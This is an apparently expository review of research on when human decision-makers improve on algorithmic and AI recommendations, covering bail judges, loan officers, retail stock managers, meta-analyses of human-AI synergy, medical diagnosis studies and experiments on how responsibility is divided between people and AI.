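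Because the stores that followed the overrides were chosen at random, this is the most trustworthy of the field results on average. But it covers only buyers' decisions to keep parts that the model proposed removing. The trial did not test how well buyers would choose parts to add. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues applied the same design to pricing by blocking some of the price changes that managers proposed for 32,000 products in 12 countries.

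### Bail judges

A 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studies a court in a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned cases to judges more or less by chance within each shift. The researchers relied on this because a court can hardly disregard its judges' decisions at random. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases with the help of a simple scoring tool that recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers could evaluate the judges' decisions by a single measure, which they call misconduct.

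A lenient judge may override the tool often while agreeing with it about who is riskiest. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of those released commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. The tool would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would have committed misconduct, a rate of 15%, the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

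The difficulty is that this judge detained some of the 80. But other judges release nearly everyone with such low scores, and because cases are assigned by chance, their defendants are similar to hers. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against her release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them.

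On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool's. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. Of every 1,000 defendants, they released about 830, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, an estimated 147 would have committed misconduct. The 170 people they detained would have added only about 15 cases, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among those they released. The 9% is rough because a small error in the estimate of 147 would change it a lot.

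The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues found that stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, had similar experience and treated the information in the tool's scores in much the same way. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges. The main difference seems to be how judges used facts that the tool ignored. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted much. They were also more willing than stronger judges to release people whose files carried warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to others.

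In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

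A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for noise), so these differences were not just luck. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who belongs to the successful 10%, so a court that wanted to leave discretion only to its best judges would often pick the wrong ones.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether several other aims could explain why most judges did worse than the tool, as the Boston inspectors may have had other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release, so the less accurate judges do not appear to have given up accuracy for racial fairness. The tool was not especially hard to beat, since a more sophisticated model outperformed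 95% of judges.

### Small business loans

Officers at the Zhejiang lender did better than its model on average. The lender made 13,153 yuan per loan in the sample, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the model's terms. But the officers' decisions reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans, so the officers did much more than adjust its figures.

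The officers' advantage came mostly from lending more. They approved limits of about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with the model's 127,000, and charged lower interest. But the model's terms earned more per yuan of credit limit, about 9.5% compared with 8.1%. The officers' larger total therefore depends on the assumption that borrowers draw more when their limits are higher, and on the lender having the extra money to lend.

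Big loans are also unusually safe for this company because it nearly always recovers its principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying. A lender that recovered its principal less often might lose money by being equally generous. Because the company so rarely lost principal, Chen and colleagues could not examine whether officers' judgement prevents such losses, which many lenders would most like to know.

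The study is more informative about when officers do better or worse. Officers had to write down the reasons for each decision, and the researchers searched these notes for soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record in a database. For example, one officer wrote that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayment. The table gives estimates of how much each circumstance changed the value of the officer's decision.

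| Circumstance | Difference, as % of the amount drawn |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Approval in the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Approval just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
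| Borrower came from the officer's home province | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers made worse decisions when a borrower came from their home province, probably because they were too lenient with people from home. Any extra information they learned about these borrowers did not make up for the harm. The company added to the pressure to keep up with colleagues by displaying everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room.

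The last row is doubtful evidence of algorithm aversion, because a borrower with several loans may be harder for a person to assess. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of aversion because, they argue, the model handles complicated borrowers better and officers should know this. They also count requests for documents that the model had already processed as aversion. These requests reduced the value of the decision by 0.48%, but an officer who suspects fraud might sensibly make them. All these circumstances together explain only about 3% of the variation between loans, so they are a poor guide to any single override.

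In July 2024, the company introduced a new assessment of officers that gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. After the change, the benefit associated with notes on family support rose from 0.20% to 0.79%. The loss on borrowers from the officer's home province fell from 1.57% to 0.31%, and the small remaining loss could be due to chance. Officers seem to have looked harder for useful facts and done fewer favours.

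Other problems got worse. The loss when an officer was behind colleagues grew from 0.60% to 0.94%, and the loss in the busiest hours rose from zero to 0.60%. Officers also did worse than before with borrowers who had other loans. Making officers answer for results may have encouraged them to trust themselves over the model even where the model was better, and the extra care they took may have tired them.

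The study had no comparison group for the change, so other causes are possible. Around the same time, the company separated the loan officers' department from the one that finds applicants, which may itself have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The study also leaves out loans with payments remaining, and more of these presumably came from the second half of the year.

### Pressure from store owners

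The Zhejiang officers had their own reasons to be lenient, but pressure can also come from outside. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM Magazine article by Jen Choi and three fellow accounting researchers, describes a study of managers at an American car parts retailer. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. A predictive model recommended which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it. Some stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners.

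In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were overrides that managers probably should not have made, and that in another 10% managers accepted a recommendation they could have improved. By this count, only about one override in five was right, and always following the model would have given the right decision about 80% of the time, compared with the managers' 53%.

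Managers improved on the model when a part was new or demand for it was volatile, but they were only slightly more likely to override it for such parts. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, roughly the difference between overriding 50% and 48% of the time.

Independent owners tended to worry about cash and to see the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model no more often for these owners than for company stores, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores removed a part the model had recommended, compared with 7% for company stores. Many of the parts removed for independent stores would probably have sold.

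An owner may be reasonable in not wanting to pay for stock that could sit on a shelf for a year. The decision was worse if the goal is to stock what will sell, but that goal suits the retailer better than the owner. One remedy the researchers suggest is selling on consignment, so that the owner pays only for parts that customers buy. That would remove the reason for the pressure and let the manager keep their discretion.

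This study is weaker evidence on the value of overrides than the experiment with buyers, because no one selected at random which of the managers' choices to ignore. A store that doesn't stock a part can't record how many it would have sold, so the researchers had to infer which overrides were mistakes.

### What successful overrides have in common

Overrides helped most when people had information that the model couldn't access. The buyers got it from their suppliers, and the loan officers got it from half an hour with the applicant. In the trade credit experiment, too, discretion helped mainly with customers on whom the model had little data. The bail judges had less information of their own because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. Most of the information they had beyond the model's data came from a few extra lines on the page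 that showed the tool's score.

It also matters whether the information comes from someone with an interest in the decision. Store owners told managers what they wanted to stock, and applicants told loan officers that business was good. Suppliers would like their parts to stay on the shelf, which might help explain why the buyers kept so many old parts, though the experiment did not test this. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of the store owner study by the accounting body that sponsored it, reports that specialists in stock planning made worse decisions than generalists. It also stresses the value of diverse information, and generalists may hear from more people.

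All four models were predictive, and language models may reduce this advantage. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on 2,000 examples and then used it to find the soft information in thousands of loan officers' notes. But somebody still has to get a family to talk about whether a son will help with repayments, and judge whether he means it.

The decision-makers also received different feedback. A buyer who keeps a part can see whether it sells, and the Zhejiang officers are now accountable for a default rate. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't learn whether a detained one would have behaved well. This may be why years of experience did not make the judges noticeably better.

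### Why a supervisor may never find out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that even a sensible person may not learn over time how far to trust a model. The paper considers a person who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Because each case matters, she does what seems best for that patient rather than experimenting to test the machine. She learns whether the machine was right only if she goes ahead with the biopsy.

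Suppose a doctor thinks that her machine is equally likely to be good or mediocre. When a good machine recommends a biopsy, it finds a tumour 90% of the time, and a mediocre one does so 60% of the time. If the first biopsy finds nothing, the chance that the machine is good falls to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

She would need four successful biopsies in a row before she again thought the machine was more likely to be good than mediocre. But because she now trusts it less, she overrules more of its recommendations, and biopsies she doesn't perform can't restore her trust. She may therefore take a very long time to recognize that a machine is good if its early results were unlucky.

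De Véricourt and Gurkan find that under some conditions a decision-maker never makes up her mind about whether the machine is better than she is. She regularly overrules it but never dismisses it altogether. She may also become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that someone who keeps overriding an algorithm need not be averse to algorithms, because the job itself may prevent her from learning whether she or the algorithm is better.

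This result is theoretical and depends on the missing outcomes never being observed, but a doctor might discover an overlooked tumour a year later. Still, the result explains how careful people could keep making harmful overrides, and why telling them to trust the model more, or less, may not help.

An organisation can collect the evidence that its staff never see. The Zhejiang lender could apply the model's terms to a random one in twenty of the loans whose limits its officers wanted to raise. It would lose some profit if the officers were right, but it would soon learn whether a borrower with a limit of 100,000 yuan draws 50,000 or all of it.

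## Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Researchers use "augmentation" to mean that a person does better with an AI than alone, and "synergy" to mean that the two together do better than either would alone. If a person has to make the decision, for example because the law requires it, augmentation is a good enough reason to give them an AI. But if an organisation is free to let the AI decide, keeping a person involved improves the results only if there is synergy.

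### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on predictive models. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. Many tested several versions of a task or a system, which gave 370 results in all.

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and error rates, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

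g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose the baseline averages 70 points on a test and the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary, is 10 points. A g of 0.5 then means that people and AI together average 75. To measure augmentation, the baseline is the person alone. To measure synergy, it is the person or the AI, whichever did better.

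Augmentation averaged 0.64 and synergy averaged −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the example test, people with AI would score 6.4 points higher than people alone, but 2.3 points lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Average synergy was 0.46 where people alone did better than the AI, and −0.54 where the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, more than either managed alone. A person who is good at a task may also be better at telling when the AI is wrong. That would matter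 a great deal here, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed.

Average synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The figure for creation comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be. Creative work may have gone better because it mixes ideas with routine writing or drawing, so the person and the AI can each do the part they are better at. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

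In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro suggests that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. This mistake is easy to make because comparing staff before and after they get an AI measures only augmentation, which is how much better people do with the AI than without it, and not whether the AI would do better alone.

### The 2026 update

Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and excluded simple predictive models. As of October 2026, their data set has 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The average is 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Both figures are close enough to the earlier ones that the differences could be due to chance.

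The synergy figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments. The other experiments did not test the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person contributed anything. Eight of the 54 experiments had unusually large or small effects. Without them, the average is −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

People again gained more from AI when it was better than they were. AI was better mostly on decision tasks, since people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks. The large average for augmentation and the negative average for synergy may therefore have the same cause. A person gains most from an AI much better than she is, but she then has little to add.

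Both augmentation and synergy were higher in experiments that divided the labour, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks. This is weak evidence that organisations should divide decisions between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests, so a few would look important by chance, and the result for synergy (p = 0.031) could easily be one of them. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers fixed the division in advance, and their small positive average could also be due to chance.

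The pattern is similar in health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in setups where one party handed the case to the other. Some ways of dividing the work may therefore be worse than sharing it.

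The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because about 93% of the variation in the augmentation results, and 94% in the synergy results, reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The experiments also had to appear in a peer-reviewed publication, which takes time, so most presumably tested models older than those organisations now use. Small experiments reported larger augmentation than big ones, which may mean that some small experiments with disappointing results were never published.

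The baseline for synergy is also slightly too high. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the analysis compares their combined performance with that higher score. This bias is small when one is far better than the other, so it can't explain most of the shortfall where the AI is much stronger.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from a different company check random samples of 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of those on which full papers to include. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but even with no errors in a sample of 30, up to about a tenth of all the papers could contain errors.

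### When a person adds to the AI

The condition for beating the AI is simple. If the person has the final say, then

correct decisions together = correct decisions by the AI alone + AI errors she corrects − correct AI answers she spoils.

Suppose an AI gets 85 of 100 decisions right. A manager corrects 6 of its 15 errors but changes 9 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Together they get 85 + 6 − 9 = 82 right, so the company would have done better using the AI alone.

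She overrides the AI more often when it is wrong, rejecting 40% of its wrong answers and only about 11% of its right ones. But because the AI is usually right, she still spoils more answers than she corrects. If the AI improves to 95 correct decisions and she overrides at the same rates, she corrects 2 errors and spoils 10 correct answers, which leaves 87. Their joint score rises by 5, but she now lowers the AI's score by 8 decisions instead of 3.

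For synergy, the manager and the AI together must also beat the manager alone. Suppose she would get 75 of the 100 decisions right without the AI, and the cases divide as follows.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the manager does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | Keeps the shared answer | 65 |
| Only the manager | 10 | Keeps her answer in 6 cases | 6 |
| Only the AI | 20 | Accepts the AI's answer in 11 cases | 11 |
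| Neither | 5 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

The AI raised her score from 75 to 82, which is augmentation but not synergy. If she had always chosen the right answer when they disagreed, she would have scored 95. She and the AI therefore have different strengths, but she can't tell well enough which of them is right.

Campagner and colleagues generalize this into two conditions. If the person never departs from an answer on which she and the AI agree, synergy requires what they call human correction, meaning that most of her overrides are right, and algorithmic correction, meaning that the AI is right more often than wrong when she switches to its answer. The manager meets the second condition, with 11 switches right and 4 wrong, but fails the first, with 6 overrides right and 9 wrong.

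An organisation often needs to check only one kind of correction. If the AI is more accurate than the person, checking human correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. If the person is more accurate, checking algorithmic correction is enough. But people sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the AI agreed. If this does more harm than good, the net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net loss from abandoning those answers.

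The example also shows why sensible use of advice doesn't guarantee synergy. The manager accepts good advice more often than she rejects it (11 cases to 9) and rejects bad advice more often than she accepts it (6 to 4). Researchers often call this appropriate reliance and treat it as the goal. She still does worse than the AI because, when they disagree, she gets twice as much good advice as bad, and so she rejects more good advice than bad.

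### Seven sets of diagnoses

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of medical data. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in two studies, of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, and simulated in the other five. The last two columns of the table show totals of the relevant cases, calculated from the researchers' counts.

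| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
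| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Clinicians and AI together beat the better of the two (synergy) for spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions, the only three tasks on which clinicians alone did better than the AI. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction failed in the four without synergy.

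Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and so stop catching errors they could have caught. This is plausible. People who seldom need to correct an AI may get out of practice, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application with the better AI than with the weaker one.

However, the counts suggest that these four failures happened mostly because clinicians were too reluctant to accept the AI's corrections, rather than too willing to accept its mistakes. Clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis 1,339 times when the AI was right, and gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 169 times. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept it in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the study, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study, where there was synergy.

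The procedure may have contributed to this, because people who have written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. Campagner and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first as one way to prevent over-reliance on the AI. If doing so also makes people less willing to change their answers, it suits tasks on which they are better than the AI and does harm on the others.

Some of the gains may also have come from clinicians looking at the case again. In 245 of the 1,199 corrections in the colorectal study, the clinician and the AI had both been wrong at first, so the clinician can't have got the right answer by choosing between those two answers.

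A strong AI also leaves people fewer errors to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small language model, with people recruited online, on questions that ranged from factual knowledge to detecting deception. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers could have raised the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. Choosing between them based on confidence added only 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Showing people the model's likely answers helped them mainly when those answers included the right one. Specialists would presumably have caught more of the model's errors, but much stronger models were also available.

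### Advice and conversation

In all seven medical studies, the AI gave an answer and the clinician could accept or reject it. People can also question a language model, give it hints and ask it to try again. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found clear synergy when people worked this way. Its data covered 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model.

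People alone got 55.5% of the questions right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that got 39% right alone, raised it by an estimated 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they can't just have been copying its answers.

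Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment with 1,621 people, in which an AI gave advice and an explanation but people could not reply. Nearly all the gains came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. People with the AI achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

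The two experiments used different questions and systems, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. A person who talks to a model also gives it several chances to find the answer, and a fairer test might give the model several chances when it works alone. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are also old models by now, and a current one would get many more of these questions right, leaving people less to add. Even so, the study is the best evidence here that the negative average for synergy partly reflects how researchers have asked people and AI to work together.

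It also suggests that some people are better than others at working with AI. People who did best alone were likely to do well with the AI, but the rankings changed considerably. Those who were better at working out what information was available to the AI gained more from using it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. A company that lets only its best analysts overrule a model may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

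### Chances to learn

Another objection to the negative average is that most experiments gave people no way to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session with 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave people outcome feedback, meaning the right answer after each case.

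Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the average was 0.30, but this comes from only 24 results and could still be chance. With explanations but no feedback, the average was −0.31 across 148 results, which is unlikely to be chance. An explanation may contain clues about whether the AI is right, but people can learn which clues to trust only if they see how the cases turn out. Otherwise, they may simply find the explanation convincing, as the innovation evaluators seem to have done.

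None of the 74 studies compared people who got feedback with people who didn't on the same task, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Berger and colleagues allowed for a dozen such differences one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. The image-classification experiment in *Enhancing AI Use* did vary whether people got feedback, and feedback helped only when they could also see how certain the AI was.

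Most studies report only an average over the whole session, which hides any improvement towards the end. Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case in three studies, and found that they learned to side with an AI that was better than they were if they had useful information. But this learning mainly brings the pair's accuracy closer to the AI's. To exceed it, people must also learn to recognise when the AI is wrong, and a good AI makes few errors to learn from.

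The objection therefore weakens the claim that people and AI rarely complement each other, but it doesn't help an organisation whose staff, like the bail judges, often can't find out whether they were right.

### When people overrate a better AI

A better AI can even lower the joint score, as in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, present a mathematical model in which this happens because people overrate the AI. A worker has a fixed number of hours to spend on projects. She sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and she reviews the result and tries to fix any failure. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects:

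successful projects = hours available ÷ (setup time + review time) × (1 − AI's failure rate × e^(−review time)).

One hour of review fixes about 63% of the AI's failures, and a second hour fixes the same share of those that remain. The worker chooses the review time she expects to produce the most successes. If she knows how good the AI is, a better AI always helps, because she can safely review less and take on more projects.

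Now suppose she knows that the AI has become more powerful but overestimates how much this helps with her particular work. The table shows what happens if she has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and she overestimates this effect by a factor of 3.5.

| AI's real success rate | Success rate she expects | Review per project | Projects | Successes | Successes if she judged the AI correctly |
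|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 69 minutes | 47 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31% | 35 minutes | 63 | 31 | 33 |
| 18% | 50% | None | 100 | 18 | 35 |
| 50% | 91% | None | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 18%, her successes fall from 31 to 18, far fewer than she would have without AI, because she stops reviewing projects when she thinks half will succeed anyway. Her overestimate no longer matters once the AI is good enough that reviewing really isn't worth her time.

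Qi and Wang prove that if people overrate an AI strongly enough, there is always a range in which a better AI makes things worse. People who underrate it spend too long on each project, so they still gain from a better AI, but they gain less.

The fall in this example happens only with a weak AI, since review stops being worthwhile once the AI succeeds half the time. If each project took four hours to set up, review would be worthwhile until the AI succeeded 80% of the time, because each failure would waste more time. Wasted time is also the only harm from a failed project in this model. If a failure could lose a customer or injure someone, review would be worthwhile even with a much better AI, and overrating the AI would do more damage.

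Unlike the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model, these workers would want to check more if they knew how good the AI really was. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows how hard it can be to judge such tools from one's own experience.

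Qi and Wang present no data of their own and assume that, as the AI improves, people keep overrating it by the same factor. People might instead learn from their failures, but Qi and Wang doubt they will learn fast enough, because new models arrive within months and the same model can be good at one task and poor at another.

The firm can lose more than the worker. If it pays for each use of the AI, it pays for 100 attempts in the third row of the table, when she would take on only 54 projects if she judged the AI correctly. Charging her part of the cost would give her a reason to take on fewer projects and review them more carefully, but she will stop using the AI if the charge is too high. The firm could also test the AI on its own projects and tell her the results. If she learned that the AI succeeds 18% of the time, she would spend about 51 minutes reviewing each project, and her successes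 would rise from 18 to 35.

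## Who feels responsible and who is blamed

How carefully a person checks an AI's recommendation, and whether she overrides it, also depends on how a mistake would affect her personally. She may feel responsible for the result. She may expect blame from her boss, her customers or the public. She or her employer may also face legal liability, meaning penalties that a court or regulator can impose. Studies often mix up these three, but they can fall on different people. A loan officer may feel guilty about a default even though nobody blames her and only the bank is liable.

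Suppose a manager has to answer a yes-or-no question, and let q be the chance, in her view, that the model is wrong. A mistake costs her F if she followed the model and O if she overrode it. She has a personal reason to override when q × F is greater than (1 − q) × O, which means when

q > O ÷ (O + F).

Suppose a decision-maker can either accept a model's recommendation or override it. If a mistake is equally bad for her either way, she overrides whenever she thinks the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistake after an override is three times as bad for her, she overrides only when she is at least 75% sure the model is wrong, so she accepts many recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong.

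Feeling responsible can reduce this distortion. Suppose the blame for a mistake counts as 1 if she followed the model and 3 if she overrode it, and her own guilt adds 4 in either case. The threshold for overriding the model is then 7 ÷ 12, or about 58%. But this works only if she feels equally responsible for both kinds of mistake, and she may feel less responsible for one that the model suggested.

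### Sharing a mistake with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide responsibility in four experiments with 1,801 participants recruited online. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was either the participant or another employee, and the other was an AI system or a colleague. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two.

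The table shows the average share, out of 100, that participants assigned to the person. The effect size is the difference in standard deviations.

| Mistake | Person judged | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a colleague | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (302 people) | Participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Loans too big to repay (296 people) | Participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
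| Discrimination (601 people, with the next row) | Participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Discrimination | Another employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Falsified client finances (602 people, with the next row) | Another employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |

People were less inclined to shift responsibility to their partner when it was an AI, even though they could easily have blamed it. They took more responsibility themselves, but in the first experiment their share was still slightly less than half.

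Participants also disagreed more about the AI than about a colleague. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of their answers was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) offers a possible reason. It found that people who think machines can't be blamed don't blame them, while people who think machines can be blamed hold them as responsible as anyone else. A mixture of the two groups would give the human a larger share on average and make the answers vary more.

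Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the human's larger share of responsibility to people seeing an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the experiment with 602 people, participants also rated how independently each team member could act. These ratings accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI partner raised the human's share. The researchers found no support for two other explanations: an AI partner did not make people feel that their own worth was threatened, and how much of a mind they thought it had did not explain how they divided responsibility.

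The evidence for the autonomy explanation is correlational, because nobody varied how much freedom the AI had. It also comes from people judging someone else, so it may not explain why participants took more responsibility themselves.

A larger share of responsibility also doesn't necessarily mean a stronger feeling of it. The sliders measured how people divided responsibility, and no group imagined deciding alone. A loan officer might feel less responsible with an AI than she would by herself, and still accept more than half of the responsibility that remains. Participants also only imagined the mistake, so accepting responsibility had no consequences for them.

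### Reviewing an "AI employee"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which gave managers a more realistic task, points the other way. In the study, 813 human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, and others that the drafter was an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex.

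On average, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. But it did seem to make a difference among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, and the table shows estimates for this group. In an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked at such companies.

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
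| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice for a *Harvard Business Review* article about this research, reports similar changes without saying they come only from this group. If the group also made up 23% of the experiment, each label was tested on only about 60 of its members. The increase in requests for review is statistically clear. The shift in accountability is less certain because the difference between these managers and the rest falls just short of statistical significance.

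Asking for another review was often sensible, even if it sounds like passing on the problem. Managers earned a reward for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and faced a penalty if they had caught more. The managers in this group caught only about 37% of the errors even when the drafter was labeled a "tool". When it was labeled an AI employee, they checked less well, but their decisions about whether to ask for a review matched their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points.

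These results conflict with the bank experiments even when both compare an AI with a person. Among managers at companies with AI on the organisation chart, those reviewing ALEX-3's work took roughly 15 points less responsibility than those reviewing the human Alex's work. In the bank experiments, people took more responsibility with an AI than with a person.

The designs differ in ways that could explain this. The bank employee and the AI were partners, and an audit had already found a mistake, whereas the managers were reviewing a subordinate's draft and nothing had gone wrong yet. The bank participants also had only two options for assigning responsibility, while the managers could also assign it to their team or to the company's leaders.

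ALEX-3 may have seemed more independent because it had a name, a job and six months on the team. Managers who already worked with such agents may have taken these details seriously. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a company whose AI agent is called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people take on responsibility because an AI seems to have little freedom. If so, giving an AI a job title could lead people to take on less responsibility. A good test would keep the task the same and vary only how much freedom the AI appears to have.

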